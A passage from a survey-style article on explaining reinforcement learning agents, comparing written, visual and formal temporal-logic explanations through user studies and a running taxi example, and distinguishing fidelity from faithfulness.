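| Belouadah and colleagues | Access to the policy network, a description of how the environment works, warnings about common errors and, for smaller models, training examples |
| *TalkToAgent* | Explanation tools for the language model to choose from |

Captioners, like predicates, can leave out the detail that the agent responds to. If a captioner omits the colour of a door and the agent responds to colour, no summary based on the captions can give the real reason for the agent's action. The decision-path method needs named, structured features, so it can't work directly from images. Zhang and colleagues also expect it to work poorly in specialised fields that the language model knows little about, and for low-level actions such as a series of motor commands.

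The designer also has to correct the language model's mistaken assumptions about the environment. In the search-and-rescue task, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 treated rubble as an obstacle, which it isn't in that simulation, and reversed north and south. The researchers added instructions on both points to the prompt, which they could do because they had built the environment and could recognise the mistakes.

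## Text compared with visual explanations

Most readers will notice a mistake in a written explanation only if they can compare it with what the agent does. Visual explanations make this comparison easier because they show the agent's recorded behaviour or numbers from its policy, and they are less likely to contain an invented reason. But viewers must interpret more for themselves.

### What viewers have to work out for themselves

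Researchers usually call heat maps of an agent's input *saliency maps*. One way to make them is to change part of the input, run the network again and colour that part according to how much the output changed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) changed whole objects instead of single pixels in a small strategy game. For example, their software removed a tank, turned a friendly object into an enemy or altered an object's health by 30%. The objects whose changes affected the output most got the brightest colours.

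When the taxi is on the square above Y, moving the passenger from Y to G changes the best action from south to north, so a saliency map would highlight the passenger. A viewer would learn that the passenger's location matters, but not how, because the map could look the same whether the taxi was driving toward the passenger or avoiding them.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment on how well people can interpret saliency maps. Participants watched clips of an agent playing Pacman and judged whether a set of maps matched each clip. They were right 56.5% of the time in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second. Guessing would score about 50% if half of the maps matched. So people can learn to connect the maps with the game, but they improved only modestly, and matching a map to a clip is much easier than explaining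 a move. When the researchers asked why Pacman had moved as she did, participants had to supply the purpose themselves.

Reward bars show how different kinds of reward contribute to a Q-value. Before training, the designer sorts the rewards into a set of types, C. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type, and their sum is the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

Here are the taxi's Q-values on the square above Y, split into three types. Each number in the middle columns would be one bar.

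| First action | Steps | Wrong pickup or drop-off | Delivery | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | −7 | 0 | +20 | 13 |
| East or west | −8 | 0 | +20 | 12 |
| North | −9 | 0 | +20 | 11 |
| Pick up or put down | −7 | −10 | +20 | 3 |

The bars make it obvious why trying to pick up a passenger here scores only 3. They also show that south beats north purely because it saves two steps. But they don't show why north takes longer, so the viewer still has to find the passenger on the map.

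Video has the opposite strength, because viewers see the route but not the numbers behind it. Nobody wants to watch hundreds of complete episodes, so software has to choose the clips. HIGHLIGHTS, a widely used method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, chooses moments when a wrong action would be costly. It measures the importance of a state as

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

While the agent runs, the software keeps a fixed number of the most important states, each with a few steps before and after it. A new state replaces the least important one if it scores higher. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, which stops the video from repeating near-identical scenes.

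HIGHLIGHTS shares a problem with CAPS, which scores states by the same gap for some policies. The gap never varies for a perfect taxi, so no new state could replace an old one, and the video would show whatever the taxi did first. Even when the scores vary, a viewer has to infer why the agent acted as it did and whether it usually acts that way.

Interactive charts let the user choose what to look at. PolicyExplainer has eight linked panels, including a list of states ordered by how much better the best action is than the average one. On the square above Y, the best of the six Q-values is 13 and their average is 9, so the score is 4. When the taxi reaches Y, the score falls to 2.5. The score can differ between a perfect taxi's states, but here it differs mainly because two actions incur the fine on the square above Y and only one does at Y.

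The user selects states from a list and sees their possible actions as rectangles coloured by Q-value. The user clicks the best action to ask why the agent takes it, or drags from it to another action to ask why the agent doesn't take that one instead. The answer is a coloured line through the relevant features and their values, with a pie chart showing how many states it covers. The line shows the conditions as explicitly as a sentence would, but the user has to learn to read the display and decide which states to ask about.

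### Saliency maps and reward bars together

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 university students, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. At each of 14 decision points, the agent in their game had to attack something in one quadrant of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies were damaged. Participants predicted each attack before seeing what the agent did.

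One group then saw only the action and its result. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding advantage for saliency maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.086).

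The reward bars also helped some participants notice a flaw in the agent. Its network predicted large penalties for damaging allies, even for many actions that attacked enemies. This was hard to see from the agent's moves, because it appeared never to attack an ally when it had another option. All eight participants who described the flaw had seen reward bars. A text summary written from a log of the agent's moves would probably have missed it.

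Saliency maps may also have drawn attention to the agent behaving differently when it was about to die. Fifteen people noticed this, and ten of them had seen the maps. But about half of all participants had seen the maps, so at least ten of the fifteen would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also singled out this observation from the 18 they counted.

These explanations took a lot of effort to use. Participants began with a 20-minute tutorial and then had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The software could make five saliency maps for every reward bar, and with six types of reward and four quadrants to attack, one decision could have up to 120 maps. Even so, no group showed signs of getting better at predicting the agent's moves during the session.

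The tutorial had to explain the pictures in words. It described saliency maps as being "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which is easy to remember but misleading, because the agent has no gaze and the maps measure how much its output changes when the input changes. No group received a written explanation of the agent's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have worked better than the pictures.

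### How the choice of clips affects judgement

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that people can form very different opinions of the same agents depending on which video clips they see. So video may not be as objective as it seems next to a written summary, even though every clip shows something the agent really did.

The researchers trained three agents to play Frogger. One played well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. The third had such a large penalty for falling in the river that it never tried to cross, so it never got past level 1.

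The software chose clips in 11 ways. Participants watched clips of all three agents side by side and rated how likely each was to reach advanced levels and how much help it needed. The researchers called the agents "players" so that people would take them for humans. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, each of whom saw six of the 11 selections.

The table shows how far people's ratings were from the truth for seven of the selections. A score of 0 means the pattern of ratings across the three agents matched the pattern of their actual performance, and 1 is the largest possible mismatch. The researchers measured performance by the levels the agents reached and the lives they lost.

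| Clips shown | Error about advanced levels | Error about needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a bad moment to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of common situations helped people judge accurately which agents could reach advanced levels, but people judged poorly which ones needed help. Clips of rare situations had the opposite effect. A mixture of common and rare situations worked well for both judgments. When the clips were more varied, with one of each kind, people made large errors and were the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused them.

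Confidence otherwise changed little. The choice of clips had no significant effect on it by the study's standard, so people who saw misleading clips were about as sure of their answers as people who saw informative ones.

On another of the study's measures, the errors for the agent that avoided the river were 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 for every selection, but this does not show that viewers misjudged the agent. The measure compares how much the values vary as well as their averages. The agent reached the same level and lost the same number of lives in all 2,000 test games, so any disagreement among viewers would have produced a score close to 1, even if their average rating was right.

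HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips by only one rule, and Sequeira and Gervasio describe the result as typical of an agent's best performance. An experiment that compares text with a HIGHLIGHTS video therefore tests that selection of clips, not video in general.

### Two studies with opposite results

Two user studies have compared text directly with visual explanations. Participants preferred text in one study and visual explanations in the other. In the earlier study, Mishra and colleagues asked ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning to use both PolicyExplainer and a text tool based on Hayes and Shah's method. With each tool, the students studied nine explanations of the taxi's behaviour and told the researcher when they thought they understood.

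| Question | Mean time with charts | Mean time with text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

All ten students preferred the charts. The lowest rating for the charts' ease of understanding was above the highest rating for the text's. Some students gave up on the text, and one complained that it took "too much of mental effort". The times for text cover only the explanations that people finished, so they probably understate how difficult the text was. For "when?" questions, the times were almost equal, but perhaps only because the students who would have taken longest had stopped trying.

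In the later study, Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant watched two minutes of an agent looking for a key and unlocking a door, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of the same agent. Participants rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

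These results are compatible because the studies compared different kinds of text and visual explanations. Mishra and colleagues used template text that listed every condition for an action. SySLLM used text written by a language model to describe patterns such as heading for the nearest key. PolicyExplainer let people ask questions and showed them the conditions, while people given the HIGHLIGHTS video could only watch and guess. In both studies, people preferred the explanation that left them less to interpret.

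The questions also differed, with Mishra and colleagues asking mainly about particular states and Admoni and colleagues asking about an agent's behaviour as a whole. Length alone can't explain the preferences, because the SySLLM summary that Admoni and colleagues print in full is about 500 words long.

### What else could explain the preferences

The tools in the chart study also differed in several other ways. For a "when?" question, PolicyExplainer showed only the three rules that covered the most states, so people had less to read. It also drew its conditions from a different model of the policy. A fairer test would have compared PolicyExplainer with text that stated the same three rules.

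Students using the charts could also look at the other panels, which included an animation of the taxi's route. PolicyExplainer also named the agent's current subgoal, such as picking up the passenger. All ten students found the subgoal and the views of states and routes particularly helpful, so some of the visual tool's appeal may have come from its text.

The study measured how soon people felt they understood but didn't test whether they were right. The times also don't include learning to use the charts. The students had hands-on training, and two of them recommended adding a tutorial. When three HIV researchers reviewed PolicyExplainer, a visualization expert operated it for them.

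All participants in the SySLLM study watched two minutes of video before rating anything. The text then gave them an interpretation of what they had seen, while the HIGHLIGHTS video mostly gave them more footage of the same kind. Their answers show that people like to read a summary after watching an agent, but not how they would have rated the text without watching the agent first.

Several participants valued the text because it described what one called "information that isn't visible in the video". But readers are also least likely to notice mistakes in this information. The printed summary suggests that the agent has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. In fact, Admoni and colleagues let the agent see every square within a 180-degree field in front of it. The summary also gives the number of episodes as 70, although the method logged 50. The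 70 may have come from the limit of 70 steps per episode, which was in the language model's prompt.

### Preference and performance

Admoni and colleagues also tested whether the summaries helped people recognise an agent. Participants received a summary in one format and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos, repeating the task for three agents. Both groups did better than chance, and their results did not differ significantly for any agent. The small differences favoured one format for two agents and the other for the third.

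For an agent that could see only a three-by-three area, people given the text were significantly more confident in their answers than people given the video, but not significantly more accurate. The text may therefore have raised their confidence without improving their accuracy.

This test may have favoured the video group, because they could match videos by appearance, while people with the text had to work out what the described behaviour would look like. Everyone had also seen both formats for one of the agents earlier in the study, which would have made the two groups more alike. The result is too uncertain to show that text and video work equally well, but people strongly preferred text, and it clearly did not give them a similarly large advantage in recognising agents.

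Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found almost the reverse. They studied teams of agents that act without a central controller, such as search-and-rescue robots. Because each agent chooses its own actions, the team can complete its tasks in different orders. Their software works out which tasks must come before others, then presents a table showing which agents do each task and a list of ordering rules in English.

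Twenty people used this format, a table with rules, and an older one that showed a separate graph for each agent. They answered six questions with each, such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the table and rules and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference, and took about the same time. They rated the new format significantly higher on only one of seven measures, completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and with that many measures, one such result could easily be chance.

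The participants learned their scores on the questions before they gave these ratings, so their lack of enthusiasm can't be explained by not knowing how well they had done. Boggess and colleagues suggest people may have found the flowchart style of the graphs more familiar.

The two formats also contained different information. The graphs didn't show how agents worked together, so people had to compare them and guess. Each graph highlighted one agent's most likely sequence of tasks, but those sequences might not be the most likely combination for the team. The new format's advantage may therefore come as much from its content as from its use of words.

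A second study by Boggess and colleagues supports this explanation because better content improved both performance and preference when both formats were written. The study compared their new explanations, which separated what must happen from what may happen, with text that left out the uncertain conditions. The 21 participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations and rated them higher on all seven measures.

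The table and rules may not work as well for larger teams. For each team, the interface showed the three most common plans out of 100 episodes. In the largest rescue task, with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 episodes produced different ordering diagrams, so no plan would be more common than the others and any three would cover only three episodes.

A designer who relies on ratings could therefore reject a format that helps people answer questions, or choose one that mainly makes them feel confident. Ratings and performance also diverged in the study of goal identification. Ratings don't measure what people have understood, but they are still useful because people won't learn much from an explanation they refuse to read, as some students in Mishra and colleagues' study did.

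### Words and pictures together

Text and pictures could make up for each other's weaknesses. Admoni and colleagues propose attaching video evidence to each pattern in a written summary, so that a reader could check a claim such as "it turns toward the nearest key" against several examples. However, if the software looked only for clips that fitted the sentence, it would leave out the exceptions.

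Sequeira and Gervasio recommend adding text to video clips of an agent. A short description could explain why the software chose a clip, and figures for the agent's overall performance could keep viewers from judging it by a few unusual moments. One of the HIV researchers who reviewed PolicyExplainer also asked for more annotations, to help people who don't know computer science.

The evidence for combining formats is limited. In Gkatzia and colleagues' weather game, adding graphs to text brought no significant gain, and Wu and colleagues' tests of LangXRL didn't separate the effects of its sentences and its replays. Anderson and colleagues' experiment shows that two kinds of picture can work better together, and its design would also suit a test of text and video. One group would get text, one video, one both and one neither, and all four would predict what the agent does next.

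A second format also gives people more to take in. In the Frogger results, the most varied selection of clips was one of the least useful, so more material may not always be better.

### Choosing a format for the question

No study has compared all of these formats with the same information in each, so any judgment about which format suits which question is based partly on what each format can express.

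Sentences work well for answering questions about conditions and order, such as when the taxi goes south from a particular square. The results from Boggess and colleagues suggest that people can also learn from written rules which task must come first. If there are dozens of conditions, a chart that lets people look at a few at a time is probably better than a paragraph listing them all.

Reward bars are best for questions about trade-offs, such as whether an agent took a longer route because it was safer or because it was worth more points. A saliency map shows only which part of the input the decision depends on. It can help a developer notice that an agent is responding to the wrong object, but a layperson would usually need a sentence explaining it.

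Maps and video convey movement better than text does. A route drawn on the map would immediately show that the taxi is driving away from a waiting passenger to get around a wall. Video can also show hesitation or a near miss that nobody thought to describe.

To judge how well an agent performs overall, people need to know how often it succeeds or fails, which a handful of clips can't show. The sentence "The taxi completed 97 of 100 trips" would be more useful for this than a video of any three trips. Someone deciding whether the taxi is safe would then want to see video of the three failures.

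## Text compared with formal explanations

Someone who wants to watch the taxi's failed trips first has to decide what counts as a failure, and ordinary English can leave that ambiguous. Formal explanations use a notation in which each expression has one exact meaning. The few studies of real readers give little support to many researchers' assumption that people can also interpret the notation easily.

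### Rules, trees, programs and temporal logic

The best policy on the square above Y fits into a *rule list*:

1. If the passenger is aboard and bound for Y, go south.
2. Otherwise, if the passenger is waiting at Y, go south.
3. Otherwise, go north.

The reader starts at the top and uses the first rule that fits. A decision tree would test the same conditions one at a time. A *program* can also store intermediate results. For the taxi, it could set a variable called "next stop" to the destination if the passenger is aboard and to the passenger's location otherwise, then take the shortest route there. Those two lines cover all 25 squares, but the reader has to work out the shortest route to predict a move.

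These three formats give an action for each state. *Temporal logic* describes the order of events over a whole run. A widely used version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds four main operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Usual symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| always x | G | x holds at every step from now on |
| eventually x | F | x holds at some step, now or later |
| next x | X | x holds at the next step |
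| x until y | U | y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before it |

For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the exact definition of "until" is

$$x\ \text{until}\ y \iff \exists j:\ y \text{ holds in } s_j \text{ and } x \text{ holds in } s_i \text{ for every } i<j$$

"Eventually y" is then short for "true until y", and "always x" is short for "not eventually not x".

### One taxi requirement in English and in logic

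Take the requirement "Never drop the passenger before reaching the destination." Let "drop" be true at a step where the taxi puts the passenger down, and let "arrived" be true when the taxi is at the destination with the passenger aboard. One translation is

$$\neg\text{drop}\ \ \text{until}\ \ \text{arrived}$$

(The passenger has to be part of "arrived". Otherwise a taxi that started on the destination square would meet the requirement at once, and could then fetch the passenger and put them down anywhere.)

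If the taxi is carrying the passenger to R and gets stuck behind the new wall, driving north forever, it never drops the passenger but never reaches the destination either. The English sentence leaves it unclear whether this breaks the rule. It does under the formula, because "until" requires "arrived" to become true at some step. Allowing this behavior requires a "weak until", which also accepts a run in which the taxi never drops the passenger, even if it never arrives.

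The formula is also easy to misread. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman et al., 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A child would expect a cookie once the homework was done, but the formula doesn't guarantee one. Similarly, the taxi formula doesn't require the taxi to put the passenger down on arrival, and it doesn't restrict what happens afterward. A third version, "always (drop → arrived)", means that whenever the taxi puts the passenger down, it is at the destination.

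| What the taxi does on a trip to R | Not drop until arrived | Weak version | Always (drop → arrived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the passenger down at R | Met | Met | Met |
| Drives into the new wall forever | Broken | Met | Met |
| Reaches R, drives on and puts the passenger down at B | Met | Met | Broken |
| Puts the passenger down at B without reaching R | Broken | Broken | Broken |

All three formulas are defensible translations of the English. A passenger would probably want both the third formula and "eventually drop", and only the first trip satisfies both.

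### What software can do with a formula

Because a formula has one meaning, software can check it. The usual method, model checking, tests whether every possible run of a system meets the requirement and produces a counterexample if one doesn't. With the new wall in place, a counterexample for "not drop until arrived" might start with the taxi above Y and the passenger waiting at Y to go to R. The taxi moves south, picks up the passenger, moves north three times and then keeps trying to move north forever. A developer can see from this run what went wrong.

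Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance. As *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes, it can also give the margin by which a run passed or failed. If a car must always stay more than 2 metres from other cars, the margin is its smallest distance from them minus 2 metres. A car whose smallest distance was 1.5 metres would have a margin of −0.5 metres.

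Software can't tell whether a formula expresses what its author meant. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a verification tool will apply a property even if the person who wrote it misunderstands it. If the system and the formula contain the same mistake, there will be no counterexample to reveal it. A person therefore still has to read and understand the formula.

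### Whether people can use formal specifications

*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes signal temporal logic (STL) as suitable for interpretable models, partly because it is easy to convert into natural language. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence behind such claims. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable. Three cited relevant work from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. One formula they quote requires z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. It is easy to put that into English, but a reader would still need to know what z is and why 1.69 matters.

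Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 people from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red agents. They also saw a set of STL constraints on blue's plans and had to decide whether the constraints guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan. Each participant judged 30 cases. The constraints appeared as a formula, as a decision tree, or as English text with each condition on its own line.

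On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets of constraints guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give it too, and were usually right when the constraints guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the blue team could lose. In a safety check, wrongly approving the constraints is the more dangerous mistake, because they permit a failure.

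Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants preferred the text, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. To answer correctly, participants had to consider every plan that satisfied the constraints, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped once they had found one that won. Someone reading an English description of what an agent may and may not do would still have to consider every plan it allows.

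The task was also harder than reading most explanations. Participants had to decide whether every run that fits a formula will succeed, which is harder than deciding whether one run fits it. The 45% therefore does not measure how often people misread STL.

### Common misreadings, and whether expertise helps

Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English, to write formulas for English sentences, and to judge whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Most of the questions were about coloured lights, such as whether red stays on until green comes on. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, repeated the exercise with other groups and added LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences of states. The table gives the share of wrong answers. The questions varied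 between groups, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Group | People | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | | |
| Students on a logic course, written survey | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Students on the same course, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Researchers who had met LTL before | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| *Later study* | | | |
| Students new to temporal logic | 31 | 48% | 66% |
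| Students on an LTLf course in 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Attendees of an LTLf symposium, and perhaps colleagues | 24 | 20% | 34% |

Someone who receives a formula as an explanation only has to read it, so the lower error rates for describing formulas are the relevant ones. These rates may understate misunderstanding, because a person can turn "red until green" into "red is on until green is on" without knowing what "until" requires. For this reason, the researchers also asked about particular sequences of states. On those questions, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud took "until" in its weak sense, which doesn't require the second condition ever to become true, so they would have accepted the stuck taxi's behavior.

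Expertise helped less than one might expect. In the first study, researchers made fewer mistakes than students. In the later study, people at a symposium on the logic made more mistakes than students who had recently attended lectures on it. The comparison is unfair to the symposium group, who had 15 minutes during the event (some finished later), while the students did the task as homework. Only 11 of the group claimed to know LTLf well, but a third of the formulas they wrote were still wrong.

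In Siu and colleagues' experiment, familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (ρ = 0.279). The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Published papers also contain mistakes. The 2025 paper on ASQ-IT, the tool for exploring an agent's behaviour through menus, gives two sequences to illustrate "always lane 1" but reverses them, accepting the one in which the car leaves lane 1 and rejecting the one in which it stays. Both ASQ-IT papers also define "until" so that the first condition must still hold when the second becomes true. Under that definition, a taxi that dropped its passenger off as soon as it reached R would break the rule against dropping the passenger off too early.

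### ASQ-IT: menus in front, logic behind

ASQ-IT's users never see these definitions. Amitai and colleagues first let people type questions in their own words, but the questions were often too vague for software to process. One person asked to see when "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", without saying how much time. The researchers then taught people a template language and finally replaced it with menus.

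The finished tool works like this:

1. The researchers record many runs of the agent. An expert writes predicates such as "in lane 1" and "behind another car", and the software applies them to every frame.
2. The user chooses how a clip should start and end and, if they like, a constraint on what happens in between.
3. The software turns these choices into an LTLf formula. A request for clips in which the car goes from lane 1 to lane 4 and is behind another car throughout becomes "(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)".
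4. It converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run frame by frame and signals when it finds a match.
5. The user sees up to four matching clips and can ask for more.

On average, building the automaton took about 1.2 seconds and the search 0.2. The menus for the highway task allow 30,000 different queries.

A taxi passenger could use such a tool to ask for clips that start with a passenger aboard and end with the passenger standing at the wrong stop. Any clip it returned would be a counterexample to "always (drop → arrived)". An empty result would mean only that no recorded trip contained a counterexample, whereas model checking covers every possible run. One participant set a start and an end state to see whether the agent would fail to get from one to the other, and the researcher had to explain that ASQ-IT only returns clips in which the agent succeeds.

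Amitai and colleagues tested the tool in two studies. In the first, 40 laypeople trained for about ten minutes and then matched queries to videos or written descriptions. They answered six questions with four options each, and about 90% of them were right on four of the six questions. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint on the middle of the clip. That constraint uses temporal logic more heavily than the rest of the query, so the menus did not remove the difficulty of temporal logic.

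The papers differ on how much effort the tool took. The 2023 paper reports that people found it increasingly easy to use. The 2025 paper describes the same study and reports neutral efficiency ratings, with medians between 3 and 4 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Participants spent 32 minutes on average, including training. Several wanted fewer options, but they also asked for new ones, such as control over the car's speed and its distance from others.

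In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until a particular trigger, such as being in lane 2 and above another car, and then tried to crash. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, which they couldn't choose. Amitai and colleagues report that five of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger at some point, and four of them confirmed it and gave it as their answer. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users also had the right idea but gave it up for a vaguer one. The groups are very small, but the result suggests that ASQ-IT helped people test a guess more than it helped them make one. Being able to choose clips probably mattered more than the logic behind the menus, since both groups received their answers as video.

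### What a reworded formula can lose

Readers often need a formula put into words, and people in Zhang and colleagues' study predicted better from reworded decision paths than from bare ones. But rewording can remove the precision that made the formula useful. A language model could plausibly turn any of the three taxi formulas into "The taxi doesn't put the passenger down until it reaches the destination." A reader of that sentence couldn't tell whether the stuck taxi had broken the rule, or whether the taxi could drive through R and leave the passenger at B.

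Software could check the sentence by translating it back into logic and comparing the result with the original formula. If the two differ, the software could produce a run that satisfies only one of them. This would catch many errors, but it would miss cases where a language model made the same mistake in both directions.

Translating English into logic is an active area of research. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains language models to use tools for translating English into STL, and *Feedback Makes Perfect* proposes a closed-loop method for the same task. The benchmark used with *ReasonSTL* includes "rise" and "fall" conditions for a quantity crossing a threshold. English can be ambiguous about whether such a change is required. Several of Greenman and colleagues' students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light had to be off first, while the researchers had also meant to include a light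 that was already on. A translator can express either meaning, but only the writer of the sentence knows which one was intended.

That person can judge examples more easily than formulas. In their later study, Greenman and colleagues suggest that tools show sample runs that a formula accepts, and Siu and colleagues recommend showing examples alongside a specification. For the taxi, software could describe the four trips in the table above and ask which ones break the rule. The answers would identify the formula the person meant, and the person wouldn't have to read any logic. The alternative is to train the reader, as Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) aim to do in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

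Restricted English avoids the translation problem by allowing only certain kinds of sentence, each paired with a fixed logical formula. ASQ-IT's menus do something similar. For the taxi, a designer could allow "[action] happens only when [condition]" for "always (action → condition)" and "[event] happens at some point" for "eventually event". The explanation would be "Putting the passenger down happens only when the taxi has arrived. Putting the passenger down happens at some point." The wording is stiff, but software can convert it to logic and back without losing anything, and it avoids the word "until".

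Readers may still give the permitted words their everyday meaning. One tool in Greenman and colleagues' first study used "after" for the operator that refers to the next step. Some students wrote formulas in which "after" joined two events, as in ordinary English, and the tool accepted them as valid but with a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" and report that this seems to have helped.

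## Whether the explanation is true of the agent

A sentence in restricted English can have an exact meaning and still be false of the agent. It may also describe the agent's behavior correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

### A sentence that predicts every move

Suppose the taxi has a roof light that comes on whenever a passenger is aboard, and the policy observes the light along with everything else. The policy has learned to choose its target by the light, driving to the passenger when it is off and to the destination when it is on. On a trip from Y to R, an explainer describes what the taxi does on the square above Y: "It goes north from here because the passenger is aboard. Before the pickup, it goes south."

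These words predict every move from that square as long as the light works. But the taxi turns north because the light is on, so if the light sticks on while the passenger is still waiting at Y, the taxi drives north to R anyway.

| Property | What it measures | The taxi explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How well the explanation predicts what the agent does | Perfect while the light works |
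| Faithfulness | Whether it names the factors that produced the action | It names the wrong one |
| Plausibility | How convincing it is to a reader | High |

Researchers don't always distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. *ReShap* trains its surrogate on the states that the policy visits and says this keeps the surrogate "faithful" to the agent's behaviour, although matching behaviour gives only fidelity. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "fidelity" for a test that is closer to one of faithfulness, in which researchers remove the features that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops.

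Readers can judge for themselves whether an explanation is plausible, but usually not whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, since Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for their search-and-rescue agents, and their expert could therefore check explanations against the true reason for each action. For a trained network, though, nobody has the true reasons to check against, and participants in the same study did not reliably spot hallucinations.

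Explanations can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

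Some evidence suggests that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate explanations written by other language models, and the ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness. Larger models tended to write better explanations. The paper urges caution because the sample was small. Even if the pattern holds, it mainly helps a developer choose a model, and a passenger can't use it to tell whether a particular sentence about the taxi is true.

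### Why fidelity depends on the sample

Action fidelity is the share of sampled states in which the explanation predicts the agent's action:

$$\text{action fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat a(s_i)=a(s_i)\right]$$

The sampled states are s₁ to s_N, a(s) is the agent's action in state s, and â(s) is the action that the explanation predicts. The bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses this definition. Shefin and colleagues use it too, and their graphs scored much lower when the agent was under attack.

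The choice of states can reverse a comparison between two explanations. For example, we could crudely describe what the original taxi, without the light, does on the square above Y as "it always goes north" or "it always goes south".

| States in the sample | "Always north" | "Always south" |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 states on the square, counted equally | 75% | 25% |
| Visits to the square during ordinary trips | 33% | 67% |

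This is because Y and the square above it form a dead end. A perfect taxi that starts elsewhere enters only to fetch a passenger from Y, crossing the square once in each direction, or to deliver one there, crossing it once southward. If every pair of different stops is equally likely, there are twice as many southward crossings as northward ones. Only 7 of the square's 20 states occur.

A passenger who wants to know what the taxi will probably do should prefer the score based on ordinary trips. A safety tester also needs the other 13 states, because a fault or an unusual starting position could put the taxi in one of them. *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (2025), a paper on compressing records of behaviour into small training sets, similarly distinguishes the states an expert policy visits from the states around them. It argues that errors in the surrounding states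 also affect how well a policy trained on the compressed record performs, which earlier theory had overlooked. A surrogate used to control the agent faces the same risk, since one wrong move can take the agent off the recorded route.

A high fidelity score can also be uninformative. One of the agents that *ReShap* trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games. An explanation that only named that action would have perfect fidelity on those games. It would describe the agent fairly, but it wouldn't help a developer understand why training had produced such a useless policy. A fidelity score should therefore come with the score for always guessing the most common action and a description of the sampled states.

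### Where errors enter

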